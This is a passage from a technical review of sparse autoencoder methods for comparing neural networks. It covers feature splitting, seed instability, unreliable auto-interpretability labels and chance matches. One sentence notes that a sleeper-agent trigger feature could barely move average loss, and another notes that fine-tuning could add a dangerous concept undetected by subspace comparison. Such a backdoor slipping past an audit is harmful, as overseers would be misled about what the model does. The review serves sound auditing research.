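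Training did help. Across three seeds, the fully trained SAEs explained significantly more variance than a random baseline in all 30 comparisons, and they did significantly better in 21 of 30 on the concept test and 20 of 30 on editing. The editing score was still 0.68 when the researchers tightened the cosine limit to 0.95 from 0.8, which permits a turn of 37 degrees and is arguably a generous definition of "near". But the baselines undermine the inference from a good score to a real feature. Among 73,728 features, a few will correlate with almost any concept by chance. Korznikov and colleagues present their results as a criticism of how people evaluate SAEs rather than of SAEs themselves, and they did not test crosscoders.

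### Split and absorbed concepts

*Tree SAE* (2026) illustrates feature splitting with a dictionary that has one feature for commas and another for question marks but none for punctuation in general. In the set notation of *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (2026), let $\theta$ be the set of inputs on which the broad feature would be active, and $\theta_1, \dots, \theta_r$ the corresponding sets for the narrow features. Splitting means that $\theta \approx \bigcup_j \theta_j$, with almost no overlap between the narrow sets.

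Absorption stops a general feature from activating on some inputs it should cover. For example, a feature for female names may be active on "Mary" and "Jane" but not on "Lily", because "Lily" has its own feature. The sparsity penalty encourages this, as *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) explains with an argument it credits to Chanin and colleagues. Let $w_1$ and $w_2$ be perpendicular directions of length 1 for "female name" and "Lily". Most female names produce the activation $w_1$, and "Lily" produces $w_1 + w_2$. A dictionary with one feature per concept needs both features for "Lily", each with activation 1, so the penalty is 2. Suppose instead that the Lily feature has direction $(w_1 + w_2)/\sqrt2$ and activation $\sqrt2$, and the general feature stays off. The reconstruction is still exact, but the penalty falls to about 1.41 and the number of active features falls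 from two to one.

In one sweep over many dictionaries, the mean absorption rate was about 0.35, and it was higher in wider and sparser dictionaries. The researchers measured absorption against directions fitted to labelled examples, not against the network's own units. If the network itself handles "Lily" separately, a dictionary whose broader feature omits "Lily" describes the network correctly. Splitting is even easier to defend, because commas and question marks are also real concepts, only narrower. Absorption and splitting become a problem when two dictionaries divide the same concepts differently.

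Suvorikova and colleagues worked out how splitting affects matching in an idealised case where one dictionary has a single punctuation feature and the other divides exactly the same activations among several narrow features. The activation similarity between the broad feature and a narrow one is the square root of the narrow one's share of the squared activation. With four equal shares, each similarity is $\sqrt{1/4} = 0.5$. A pipeline with a cutoff of 0.7 rejects all four pairs and reports five exclusive features, although the two dictionaries contain the same information. Matching by decoder direction would do a little better, because all five directions are identical here. A one-to-one assignment would then pair one narrow feature with the broad one and leave three false exclusives.

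Absorption does less damage to the match itself. By the same arithmetic, a general feature that has lost a third of its squared activation still has a similarity of $\sqrt{2/3} = 0.82$ to an intact one. But an accurate explainer will label the two features differently, and a causal test on text about Lily will give different results for them. A researcher could easily mistake these differences for a difference between the networks. Some newer training methods try to prevent absorption. *Tree SAE* learns general and specific features as a hierarchy, and *C²R* (2026) adds a penalty for spreading one concept over several features.

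### Features that depend on the random seed

SAE training starts from random weights set by a number called the seed. Training two SAEs on the same network with different seeds is a useful check on dictionary comparison, because any difference between the two SAEs comes from the training.

Paulo and Belrose trained such pairs on the same data in the same order. On Llama 3 8B, with 131,000 features per dictionary, the two dictionaries shared only 30% of their features. A pipeline that used their matching rule to compare Llama 3 8B with itself would therefore report 70% of its features as exclusive. On Pythia-160M, with 32,768 features per dictionary, the pair shared 42%. When they trained nine dictionaries from different seeds, about 35% of the features in one dictionary appeared in none of the other eight, and the trend suggested that this fraction would level off well above zero.

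Many of the unshared features looked real. One had the label "Abbreviated country name in United States Supreme Court case citations" and a detection score of 0.865, but its assigned partner in the other dictionary had a cosine similarity of only 0.10 and a label about something else. The second dictionary had presumably missed that concept or divided it differently. Features that recurred in more seeds had better scores on average, so some of the unshared ones were probably spurious. Paulo and Belrose concluded that a dictionary is a useful way of dividing up activation space rather than a list of the features the model truly uses.

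In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 TopK SAEs on layer 7 of GPT-2, with 16,384 features each. For every feature in one dictionary, they counted how many of the other 95 dictionaries contained a match, meaning a feature with a decoder cosine of at least 0.7. They call a feature stable if it had a match in at least 95% of the other dictionaries and unstable if it had one in at most 5%. About 52% of features were stable and 10% unstable. The unstable fraction ranged from 0.5% in one layer of Gemma-2-2B to 47% in a large dictionary for Pythia-160M. Training for longer reduced this fraction at first, but it levelled off at around 8% in the GPT-2 setup.

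The unstable features had little effect on the model. Gerasimov and colleagues removed random groups of features from the reconstruction and measured how much worse GPT-2 became at predicting the next token. They removed four unstable features for every stable one because the unstable ones were active less often. Even so, removing the stable features did much more harm. Unstable features also tended to respond to spelling. The word "substring" appeared in 39% of their labels, compared with 11% for stable features.

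Unstable features may still matter in a comparison, because the prediction loss is an average over all tokens. A feature that is very important in one rare context, such as the trigger of a sleeper agent, barely changes that average.

Testing for stability does reveal a problem that labels don't. Gerasimov and colleagues also trained SAEs on a GPT-2 with random weights. Many of the resulting features still had high detection scores, so a high score doesn't require a trained network, but hardly any of the features reappeared under other seeds. Some of them may still track a real property of the input, since even a random network's activations depend on which word it is processing.

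### Whether better training solves the problem

Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Should Prioritize Feature Consistency in Sparse Autoencoders*, are more optimistic. They argue that researchers can make dictionaries consistent by choosing the architecture and settings well, and should report consistency as routinely as reconstruction. Their measure is the pairwise dictionary mean correlation coefficient, or PW-MCC. For two dictionaries of $n$ features with decoder directions $d_i$ and $d'_i$,

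$$\text{PW-MCC} = \frac{1}{n}\,\max_{\pi}\,\sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{|\langle d_i,\, d'_{\pi(i)}\rangle|}{\|d_i\|\,\|d'_{\pi(i)}\|}$$

where $\pi$ ranges over all one-to-one pairings. It is the average absolute cosine under the best pairing, with 1 as the maximum. TopK SAEs with 16,384 features on Pythia-160M reached about 0.80. Pairs of rarely active features averaged 0.51, and pairs of the most active ones 0.96.

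This 0.80 is an average similarity, while Paulo and Belrose's 30% is the share of features that pass a strict test. *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (2026) helpfully reports both kinds of measure. The difference in measures doesn't explain the whole gap, though. Paulo and Belrose found an average similarity of 0.72 among features whose encoder and decoder matches agreed and 0.33 among the rest, so their overall average must have been below 0.72. Song and colleagues also used a smaller dictionary and picked the settings that gave the highest PW-MCC, and both choices should raise consistency.

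Song and colleagues also give a theoretical reason for optimism, a theorem on when two dictionaries must be identical apart from the order and scale of their features. It applies if both dictionaries reconstruct the data exactly with $k$ active features per input, no two combinations of $k$ features produce the same vector, and the data are varied enough. For dictionaries of $n$ features, a suitable set of $k\binom{n}{k}^2$ examples is guaranteed to be enough. That is 940,800 examples for a toy dictionary of 16 features with 3 active, and more than any dataset could hold for a real dictionary. In practice far fewer can be enough, as their toy experiment worked well with 50,000. But real SAEs never reconstruct the data exactly, so we can't use the theorem to determine whether one has found the single correct dictionary.

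Researchers also disagree about which SAE architectures give the most stable features. Song and colleagues found TopK and BatchTopK the most consistent of seven architectures. Paulo and Belrose found ordinary ReLU SAEs with a sparsity penalty more stable than TopK, as did Gerasimov and colleagues, who found only 0.3% of ReLU features unstable. But their ReLU dictionary explained 83% of the variance, compared with 89% for their TopK dictionary. The studies differ in models, training data and tuning, and I don't know which of these differences explains the conflicting results.

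More training data seems to help. In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026) compared SAEs trained on small samples of Gemma-2-2B activations with one trained on 500 million tokens. For BatchTopK, the fraction of features with a strict match in the large-data dictionary rose from 2% at 5 million tokens to 29% at 50 million. Reconstruction was already close to its final quality at 5 million, so a team that stops training when reconstruction levels off may stop much too early for comparing features.

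Consistency is also an imperfect measure of correctness. When Song and colleagues gave an SAE 160 features for 80 synthetic concepts, its match with the true directions was 0.95 but its consistency across seeds was 0.77, because different runs chose different features from several good candidates. Two SAEs with decoders fixed at the same random values would have a perfect PW-MCC without having learned any directions. Across Choi and colleagues' synthetic settings, however, consistency and recovery of the true dictionary had a correlation of 0.90. Low consistency is therefore a good reason to suspect features, but high consistency is weaker evidence that they are correct.

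A shared seed can produce false consistency. Paulo and Belrose learned from Google DeepMind's interpretability team that every dictionary in Gemma Scope, a widely used public collection, started from the same seed. They think Balagansky and colleagues' success in matching features between layers probably depended on this. If two directions each keep a cosine of 0.8 with the same initial direction and otherwise drift independently, their cosine with each other is $0.8 \times 0.8 = 0.64$, while two random directions in such a high-dimensional space would have a cosine close to 0. Anyone who matches features by decoder weights should use different seeds, or at least check how much of the similarity existed before training.

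A match between two networks is reproducible only if both features reappear when someone retrains the dictionaries. The average reappearance rate in Gerasimov and colleagues' main setup was about 75%. If the two features reappeared independently at that rate, the match would survive retraining 56% of the time, and at a rate of 30% it would survive 9% of the time. Real matches probably survive more often, because a concept prominent enough to show up in both networks is likely to be stable, an advantage that features exclusive to one network don't have.

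The obvious remedy is to train several dictionaries per network and keep the features that recur. Gerasimov and colleagues built a dictionary this way, and after brief further training it explained about as much variance as an ordinary one. But the filter favours common concepts, so it raises precision while tending to remove the rare concepts an auditor may be looking for.

### Comparing subspaces instead of features

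One objection is that single features are the wrong thing to compare. Two dictionaries may describe the same region of activation space and differ only in their choice of axes. Comparing subspaces, meaning everything a group of features can produce in combination, would then show agreement where feature matching finds none.

Gerasimov and colleagues have the best evidence for this. The unstable features in their dictionaries occupied fewer dimensions than the stable ones, and these dimensions were largely the same from seed to seed. The main directions of one dictionary's unstable features also accounted well for the unstable features of another. The researchers then reproduced the effect with synthetic data in 32 dimensions, where 80 concepts had unrelated directions and another 20 all lay in one plane. SAEs recovered the 80 almost perfectly with every seed. Features for the other 20 reappeared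 only about 25% of the time, although the subspace they covered was clearly more similar across seeds than expected by chance. The researchers caution that this is one mechanism that can cause instability and may not explain every unstable feature.

Comparing groups of features also handles splitting. Suvorikova and colleagues divide each feature's weight among several partners in proportion to squared activation. In the punctuation example, a quarter of the broad feature's weight goes to each of the four narrow ones, so none of the five is falsely reported as exclusive to one network.

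However, the overlap between subspaces has to be compared with the overlap expected by chance. By Gerasimov and colleagues' measure, the unstable features occupied 59% to 65% of the 768 dimensions, or at least 450. A random 450-dimensional subspace captures, on average, 59% of a vector's squared length. For separately trained networks, researchers would also have to align the activation spaces first, which can introduce new errors.

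Korznikov and colleagues object that people label and steer single features, so a dictionary whose features are meaningful only in groups would not support the main uses of SAEs. They also tested groups by predicting concepts from the best five features instead of the best one. With five features, the fully trained SAEs beat the best random baseline by only 3% to 8%. In five of the six setups, this lead was larger than with one feature, which mildly supports the idea that SAEs learn concepts collectively. The test is only partial because five selected features are not a subspace.

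Superposition is the bigger problem for finding differences between networks. Suppose network A represents three concepts in a plane, as in the earlier two-neuron example, and network B represents only two of them. Two of these directions are enough to span the plane, so the subspaces are identical and the comparison shows no difference, even though only A represents the third concept. A network that represents far more concepts than it has dimensions could gain or lose many of them undetected. Fine-tuning could add a dangerous concept to a model without enlarging the subspace its features span.

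## Wrong, vague and unstable labels

A feature that reliably tracks one concept can still get a bad label. The explainer receives at most a few dozen snippets, often those with the strongest activations, and condenses them into a phrase or sentence. Any later stage that uses labels then works from that text rather than from the feature.

### Five kinds of bad label

The simplest failure is a false label. Parkhamchuk and Payne, in the autumn 2025 cohort of SPAR, an AI safety research programme, checked the labels of 50 Gemma-2-2B features by hand. The labels came from Delphi, an open-source library built around Paulo and colleagues' method. One feature was labelled "short substrings" but was active on tokens ending in "u". Another was labelled as the preposition "on" but responds to nouns about television.

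A label can also be too broad. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024) gives the example of a feature active at the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop". A label covering every "stop" still got a high score, because the score depended mostly on recall. Random snippets rarely expose this mistake, since few contain "stop".

A label that is too narrow can also score well. One feature in Parkhamchuk and Payne's sample is active on "so far", "thus far" and "to date". Delphi's label, "The phrase 'so far'", scored 97.5% on detection. A researcher's label that covered all three phrases scored 59%.

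Some labels are true only of the text they came from. Van der Ben and colleagues labelled the same features from four collections of text. For one feature of Apertus-8B, a Swiss multilingual model, the explainer's label was titles and headings when it was given general web text, the passive voice when it was given Wikipedia, and assembly language when it was given code.

A label can be accurate but so general that it fits many features. In one public collection, human experts gave the label "plural nouns" to 101 features.

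Parkhamchuk and Payne rejected 19 of their 50 labels. Seven were too broad or too narrow, two were false, and three were unclear or far too long. The other seven described the input when the feature was better explained by its effect on the output. The sample was small, so 38% is a rough estimate. Because the standard was strict, it estimates the share of labels that are worse than a careful label would be, not the share that would mislead a reader.

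On 27 features, careful labels by researchers who could test their own prompts and steer the model averaged 58% on detection, compared with 85% for Delphi's. Parkhamchuk and Payne think the scorer couldn't reliably apply the qualifications in the human labels. They also built an agent that could test hypotheses about a feature. As they revised its instructions, its labels became more like Delphi's, because those scored best. Parkhamchuk and Payne set the criteria for a good label themselves, so some of the human labels may deserve their low scores. But "so far" scored higher than the fuller description, so we can't use detection scores to judge which of two labels is more complete.

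### A bad label or a patchy feature

When a feature labelled "watermelon" stays inactive on a sentence about watermelons, the label may be too broad, or the feature may have gaps, which absorption can cause. Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, tested features without using labels. They gave a language model 15 snippets that activate a feature, asked for ten new texts of the same kind, and measured the feature's sensitivity, which is the fraction of new texts that activated it.

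They tested a dictionary of about a million features for Gemma-2-2B. Of 1,347 features with label scores of at least 0.9, 82 had a sensitivity of 0.5 or less, including 23 at 0.2 or less. Poor generated texts didn't cause these low scores. People who compared the generated texts with the original snippets rated 79% of those that had failed to activate the feature as indistinguishable from the originals, compared with 83% of real activating snippets.

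About 6% of the well-labelled features missed at least half of the text they seemed to cover. The true share could be higher, because the researchers had to exclude almost 80% of the features they sampled, which either activated too rarely or stopped activating when the snippets were shortened. Average sensitivity also fell as dictionaries grew. This is a problem for comparisons between a large dictionary and a small one, because the feature for a given concept could be reliable in one but miss much of the relevant text in the other.

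Tian and colleagues also added automated labels to the instructions for writing new texts. The resulting texts activated the features less often, apparently because some labels were too general.

### Labels in other languages and scripts

A label such as "diseases and conditions" doesn't specify a language, so a reader will assume that the feature responds to diseases in any language the model can process. *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize* (Karne, 2026) tested this assumption with Serbian, which uses both the Latin and Cyrillic alphabets. Converting text from one alphabet to the other is mechanical and changes only the letters.

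The test used 300 sentences in English, Russian and both forms of Serbian, and the features of Gemma-3-27B. Karne first selected features that were active at the end of both an English sentence and a reworded Russian translation of it, which is good evidence that they respond to meaning. The labels came from Neuronpedia, a public website for browsing features, and a language model removed any that described grammar or spelling rather than content. Karne then measured how often the selected features were inactive on other versions of the same sentence:

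| Layer | English, reworded | Russian, original | Serbian, Latin | Serbian, Cyrillic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 14.8% | 16.6% | 20.8% | 21.3% |
| 31 | 9.2% | 13.7% | 20.4% | 22.6% |
| 40 | 9.1% | 15.6% | 22.2% | 25.9% |
| 53 | 7.3% | 15.4% | 25.6% | 34.6% |

At layer 53, the features failed to activate on Serbian about four times as often as on reworded English, and on Cyrillic script 1.35 times as often as on Latin script. For example, a feature labelled "Olympic athletes" was active on a sentence about a Polish skier in English, Russian and Latin-script Serbian, but not in Cyrillic Serbian. The pattern fits the amount of text available for training. English accounts for over 40% of web pages in a large public crawl, Russian for 6–7% and Serbian for less than 0.3%.

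The gap between English and Serbian is partly due to the design, because Karne chose features that were already active on the English and Russian sentences. This can't explain the gap between the two Serbian scripts, since neither was used in the selection. When a specific feature is inactive, a broader one may also represent the same meaning, so the inactivity doesn't prove that the model lost that meaning.

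The pattern was the same with a second labelling model, and the results barely changed when Karne repeated the analysis without using labels to filter out features. The problem is therefore mostly the features' limited range, which the labels omit. The labels were largely accurate on the snippets with the strongest activations, so an English-speaking auditor who checked them on those snippets would have no reason to doubt them. Two networks trained on different mixes of languages could have features with the same label but quite different ranges.

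### One label for many features

In *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability*, McCann (2026) examined the labels that human experts had given to 722 features of Gemma-2-2B and Pythia-70M for an earlier study. The experts used only 235 different labels, and 593 features (82%) shared a label with at least one other feature.

McCann also measures how much a label narrows down which feature it belongs to. If $N$ features are equally likely and label $a$ belongs to $n_a$ of them, the uncertainty that remains after reading the label is, on average,

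$$H = \sum_a \frac{n_a}{N}\log_2 n_a$$

$H$ would be 0 if every label were unique, and $\log_2 722 = 9.5$ bits if all 722 features had the same label. The actual value is 2.85 bits, about as much uncertainty as a choice among seven equally likely features.

A shared label can be correct, because each layer has its own dictionary and a network may represent plural nouns in many layers. More than half of the repeated labels appeared in several layers. But the experts' notes show that some of these features differed. For example, one "plural nouns" feature was active in algebra and another in scientific text. Some labels also recurred within a single dictionary, including "she" on ten features and "he" on nine.

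The 82% is probably higher than a random sample would give, because many of the labelled features concerned the same few grammatical topics. But McCann counted only identical wording, so "plural nouns" and "plural NPs" (noun phrases) count as different labels. McCann expects machine-written labels to collide at least as often, but hasn't tested this. Machine labels are often longer than the three words typical here, which could reduce exact repeats without making the labels more specific.

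Detection scores can't reveal the problem, because "plural nouns" may separate activating snippets from random ones equally well for all 101 features. McCann proposes a harder test called discrimination scoring. For feature $f$, take the $k$ other features $g$ with the most similar activation patterns. For each one, find snippets $t^+$ that activate $f$ but not $g$, and snippets $t^-$ that activate $g$ but not $f$. If $J(t)$ is the probability the scorer gives, after reading $f$'s label, that $f$ is active on $t$, then

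$$S(f) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{g}\Pr\big[J(t^+) > J(t^-)\big]$$

A label that fits $f$ and its neighbours equally well scores about 0.5. McCann estimates that with eight neighbours and four pairs of snippets for each, the test costs about 32 times as much as detection. McCann also suggests dividing the detection score by the number of features that share the label, which is free. This seems too crude, because an accurate label would score lower merely for recurring in another layer.

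### How much the pipeline affects the score

Van der Ben and colleagues asked whether a feature would get the same score if someone repeated the labelling with slightly different choices. They used Pythia-160M and Apertus-8B, aimed for about 250 active features in each experiment, and computed all four common scores: simulation, detection, fuzzing and purity. In each experiment they changed one thing:

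- Corpus: the text came from the Pile (a mixed collection on which the SAEs had been trained), C4 (cleaned web text), Wikipedia or GitHub code.
- Draw: the explainer saw one of five random samples of ten snippets, taken from the 100 that activated the feature most.
- Explainer: either Gemini Flash or GPT-4o mini wrote the label.
- Paraphrase: Gemini Flash reworded each label three times without changing its meaning.
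- Architecture: the features came from a BatchTopK, Matryoshka or standard ReLU SAE.

They measured reliability with the intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC):

$$\text{ICC} = \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{between}}}{\sigma^2_{\text{between}} + \sigma^2_{\text{within}}}$$

Here $\sigma^2_{\text{between}}$ is the variance due to lasting differences between features, and $\sigma^2_{\text{within}}$ is the variance among repeated scores of the same feature. An ICC of 1 means that every repetition gives a feature the same score, and 0 means that the score tells us nothing about which feature it belongs to. Estimates can fall slightly below 0 by chance, or when a whole set of scores shifts up or down together. By convention, values below 0.5 are poor and values above 0.75 are good. The first number in each cell is for Pythia-160M and the second for Apertus-8B:

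| What changed | Simulation | Detection | Fuzzing | Purity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corpus | 0.03 / 0.16 | 0.15 / 0.41 | 0.08 / 0.02 | 0.12 / 0.11 |
| Draw | −0.02 / −0.05 | 0.18 / 0.07 | 0.35 / 0.16 | −0.01 / −0.08 |
| Explainer | 0.57 / 0.44 | 0.75 / 0.85 | 0.30 / 0.13 | 0.48 / 0.29 |
| Paraphrase | 0.86 / 0.93 | 0.82 / 0.93 | 0.24 / 0.27 | 0.65 / 0.85 |

On Pythia-160M, detection scores had an intraclass correlation (ICC) of 0.178 across random draws, so less than a fifth of their variance came from lasting differences between features. For simulation scores, the share was about zero.

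Changes in the label don't explain most of this. For one Pythia feature, all five draws led to nearly the same label, about algebraic equations and variable assignments. Its simulation score still ranged from −0.18 to 0.73, while its detection score was 0.65 every time. The noise must have come mainly from the snippets used for scoring.

Detection scores are also coarse. With ten activating and ten random snippets, one misjudged snippet changes the score by 0.05. The standard deviation across features in a single draw was 0.05 to 0.06, so one mistake by the scorer can change a feature's score by about as much as scores typically differ between features.

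Van der Ben and colleagues also estimated how much of the variation came from each source, in percent (Pythia-160M / Apertus-8B):

| | Corpus | Draw | Explainer | Paraphrase | Architecture |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation | 38 / 39 | 50 / 47 | 5 / 5 | 4 / 5 | 2 / 3 |
| Detection | 60 / 46 | 20 / 17 | 11 / 9 | 8 / 13 | 1 / 15 |
| Fuzzing | 48 / 29 | 11 / 8 | 11 / 6 | 29 / 57 | 0 / 0 |
| Purity | 24 / 23 | 63 / 62 | 7 / 9 | 7 / 5 | 0 / 1 |

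These figures come from the paper's appendix, and a few in the main text differ. The five shares add up to about 100%, so they leave out the lasting differences between features. They are also approximate, because the researchers didn't run every combination of choices. Still, architecture had the smallest share in seven of the eight pairs of score and model, all except detection on Apertus-8B. A difference between two papers' label scores could easily come from the text or the sampling rather than from the SAEs.

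Some of the variation in scores between corpora may be legitimate. For example, a feature for legal citations should score differently on Wikipedia than on code. But scores were also unstable between the Pile and C4, which is harder to justify because both are general web text.

### Stable averages and unstable rankings

The average detection score on Pythia-160M stayed between 0.61 and 0.63 across the five draws. The average simulation score was visibly less stable, ranging from −0.12 to 0.52. Even a stable average isn't enough to show that a score is reliable, because the ranking of features can change while the average stays the same, and many applications depend on which features score highest.

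To measure this, van der Ben and colleagues compared the $k$ best-scoring features from each of two runs. They calculated the Jaccard index, which is the number of features in both lists divided by the number in either. They then divided the index by its value for random lists, $k/(2N-k)$, where $N$ is the number of features. They call this ratio the lift, and a lift of 1 means the lists overlap as much as random lists would.

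On Pythia-160M, the lists of the ten features with the highest detection scores overlapped across draws 2.1 times as much as expected by chance (a lift of 2.1). With about 240 features, two top-ten lists shared roughly 0.9 features on average, compared with 0.4 for random lists. The confidence interval for the lift ran from 0 to 3.2, so the true overlap may be no greater than chance. For simulation scores, the lift was 0.8.

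They propose a stability check that anyone can run before relying on label scores. The check repeats the scoring on several random draws, then computes the ICC and the lift. An ICC below 0.5 or a lift below 2 is a warning that the scores or the selected features may not replicate. None of the four scores reached an ICC of 0.5 across draws on either model. They also ask researchers to report the corpus, the sampling method, the number of draws, the explainer and at least one measure of stability.

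Averaging several draws should help. By the standard formula for the reliability of an average, $m$ independent draws that each have reliability $\rho$ give

$$\rho_m = \frac{m\rho}{1 + (m-1)\rho}$$

Averaging five draws would raise the reliability of the detection score on Pythia-160M from 0.18 to 0.52, and averaging 14 would raise it to 0.75. On Apertus-8B, it would take 14 draws to reach 0.5. Averaging does not improve a score whose reliability is zero.

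Detection scores held up when Van der Ben and colleagues reworded the labels, with an ICC of 0.82 on Pythia-160M and 0.93 on Apertus-8B, and about nine of the ten best features stayed the same. Gemini Flash both reworded and scored these labels, which might have made the scores look too stable, but the ICC was still 0.87 when GPT-4o mini did the rewording. Detection scores also held up fairly well when the explainer changed. They therefore seem to depend on a label's meaning, and their average over many features is steady enough to compare, for example, two ways of writing labels on the same features and text. The evidence against detection mostly concerns the score of a single feature from a single draw. The study tested one layer per model with one scoring model, so detection may be more or less reliable elsewhere.

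### High scores from untrained networks

A steady average is useful only if it would be lower for an untrained network. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) makes this comparison with Pythia models of 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. The researchers trained SAEs on the original models and on copies with random weights, then labelled 100 features from each SAE and scored the labels with fuzzing.

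For the largest model, the scores of the trained and random versions overlapped. The gap was clearer for the smallest model, in line with earlier work on single-layer models. In a further control, the trained model received random noise in place of each word's usual vector, so the same word had a different vector each time it appeared. Scores then fell nearly to chance, so the scoring method can at least give low scores to features that have no pattern.

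This is probably because text has its own structure. A random network still turns "watermelon" into a similar vector each time, and an SAE can learn a feature for that vector. Heap and colleagues found that features from random networks tended to be active on only one or a few tokens in every layer, while features from trained networks were active on more tokens in later layers. They measured this spread with the entropy of each feature's activation over tokens, which distinguished trained from random networks when the label scores did not.

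Heap and colleagues point out that SAEs did much better on trained chess-playing networks than on random ones, and they don't claim that SAEs learn nothing from trained networks. Korznikov and colleagues got high label scores from partly random SAEs, and Gerasimov and colleagues got them from a random GPT-2. These results support the narrower claim that a high average score isn't evidence of learned features.

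Some methods do distinguish trained networks from random ones. *The Signs Were Always There* (2026) looks for features directly in the dimensions of a model's activations, without an SAE. Its average score for Qwen 3.5-4B was 0.80 after training and 0.61 with random weights, where 0.5 is chance. None of 175 features reached the cutoff of 0.75 in the random version of Qwen or of Gemma 3-4B, though 11 did in a random Mistral 7B. These results come from a different method and a different score, so they don't contradict the result for SAE labels.

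Features for single words can produce matches that are true but uninformative. Two networks may both have a feature for "watermelon" only because both process the same text. A team could check for this by running the whole comparison again with a randomised copy of one network. Any kind of match that also appears with the randomised copy is weak evidence that the two networks learned the same thing.

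### From labels to matches

Shared labels cause the most obvious errors when a pipeline matches features by label. Suppose a team matched McCann's 722 features one-to-one with an identical copy of the set, using only the labels and choosing at random among features with the same label. Random pairing within a group of features that share a label gets one pair right on average, whatever the group's size. The team would therefore expect 235 correct pairs, one per label, and 487 wrong ones. Precision would be 33% even though the labels are accurate and the sets are identical. Some of the wrong pairs would still join features for nearly the same concept, but others would pair plural nouns in algebra with plural nouns in science. A label that is too broad causes the same problem because it enlarges the group.

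A narrow label can instead make the pipeline miss a match. If the explainer labels a feature "the phrase 'so far'" in one network and "expressions such as 'to date'" in the other, a comparison of labels may reject the pair, and the pipeline will report each feature as exclusive to its network. Labels that are true only of the text they were based on produce the same error when a team labels the two networks from different text. Using the same corpus and snippets for both networks removes this cause.

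Comparing labels by numerical similarity requires a carefully chosen cutoff. Van der Ben and colleagues converted labels into vectors with a small language model and computed the cosines between them. Reworded versions of one label averaged about 0.95. But the labels for the Apertus-8B feature, which ranged from headings to assembly language, still averaged 0.81. At a cutoff of 0.7, which is reasonable for decoder directions, all of them would have counted as the same concept.

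Label scores can cause errors even when matching doesn't use the labels. Teams often discard features with low scores to remove spurious ones. If the score is noisy, many of the features they keep will have passed by chance. Suppose the average detection score is 0.62 and a feature scores 0.74. With a reliability of 0.178, its expected score on a new draw is $0.62 + 0.178 \times 0.12 = 0.64$.

The harm is greater when a team filters each dictionary separately before matching. Suppose it keeps the better-scoring half of each. Assume that scores are normally distributed and that the two features in a true match are equally easy to label, so their scores are correlated only as strongly as two scores of the same feature. If one of them survives, the chance that the other survives too is

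$$\frac12 + \frac{\arcsin \rho}{\pi}$$

For $\rho = 0.178$ this is 56%. The other 44% of surviving shared features have lost their partners, so even a perfect matching algorithm would report them as exclusive. At a reliability of 0.75, which counts as good, 23% of them still lose their partners. Matching the full dictionaries before filtering avoids these false exclusives, because a low label score can then remove a finding from the report without making a shared feature look like a difference.

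## False matches and the choice of threshold

A match is a claim that two features, one from each network, represent the same concept. Matching algorithms can't observe concepts, so the claim always rests on some measurable similarity. Researchers use at least four kinds:

- Same contexts: the two features are most active on the same pieces of text.
- Correlated strengths: where one feature is more active, so is the other.
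- Same meaning: one description fits both features, including on text outside the sample.
- Same causal role: changing either feature has the same effect on its network's output.

Evidence that two features match in one respect isn't evidence that they match in others. Two features can be active on the same tokens but with unrelated strengths. If watermelon is the only fruit in the sample, a feature for watermelons and a feature for fruit will have correlated strengths but different meanings. Two networks may also each have a watermelon feature, with only one of these features affecting its network's output.

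### The best of many candidates

For each feature, a matching algorithm picks the most similar of thousands of candidates. With so many candidates, the highest similarity can look like a true match by chance alone, a problem that *Challenges of Big Data Analysis* (2013) calls spurious correlation.

Suppose a feature in network A is unrelated to all $M$ features of network B, and we record activations on $n$ tokens. If the activations are well behaved, each sample correlation is roughly normal, with mean 0 and standard deviation $1/\sqrt n$. The probability that one of them exceeds $t/\sqrt n$ is roughly $e^{-t^2/2}$, so about $M e^{-t^2/2}$ candidates exceed it. That number is 1 when $t = \sqrt{2 \ln M}$, so the largest chance correlation is near

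$$r_{\max} \approx \sqrt{\frac{2 \ln M}{n}}$$

For 16,384 candidates and 10,000 tokens, this approximation gives 0.044, which is slightly too high. A more careful calculation gives about 0.040. A cutoff of 0.1 would seem cautious.

The highest correlation expected by chance rises when the algorithm can combine candidate features. *Are Discoveries Spurious?* (2015) derives the distribution of the highest correlation between a variable and any combination of $s$ unrelated ones. A pipeline that matches one broad feature to four narrow ones therefore needs a stricter cutoff than one that matches single features.

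The same formula works for decoder directions, with the number of dimensions $d$ in place of $n$. In the 512 dimensions of Pythia-70m, the best of 16,384 random directions has a cosine of about 0.19 with a given direction. The blog post *Features of SAEs are universal* reports a far higher average best cosine, 0.91 to 0.93, between copies of Pythia-70m trained from different seeds. But it also reports that the copies' activation spaces differ by what looks like a random rotation, which should have reduced the cosines to chance level. One possible explanation for the high cosines is that the SAEs started from the same random directions.

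### Rarely active features

SAE features aren't well behaved in the sense that the formula requires, because they are zero on nearly all tokens. Suppose every feature is active on 10 of the 10,000 tokens, always with the same strength. The probability that two unrelated features share at least two active tokens is about

$$\binom{10}{2}\cdot\frac{10 \cdot 9}{10{,}000 \cdot 9{,}999} \approx 0.00004$$

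With 16,384 candidates, that gives 0.66 on average, so a typical feature has about one unrelated candidate that is active with it twice. Their correlation is about 0.2, more than four times the formula's estimate. The problem is worse for rarer features:

| Active tokens per feature (of 10,000) | Tokens shared by chance | Candidates that share at least this many | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 7 | about 1 | 0.06 |
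| 10 | 2 | 0.7 | 0.20 |
| 2 | 1 | 6.6 | 0.50 |

If dictionaries A and B each contain 16,384 features, and each feature is active on two of 10,000 tokens, about five features in A will perfectly match one in B by chance. Even a correlation cutoff of 0.7 doesn't remove these matches, so a pipeline should also require a minimum number of active tokens. Using more text also reduces chance correlations. For a feature active on 0.1% of tokens, the highest correlation expected by chance falls from about 0.2 with 10,000 tokens to about 0.03 with 100,000.

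Real text makes chance matches more likely than these calculations suggest. One unusual document, such as a patent or a song lyric, can activate two unrelated features many times, so ten shared tokens from one document are much weaker evidence than ten from different documents.

### Null distributions and false discoveries

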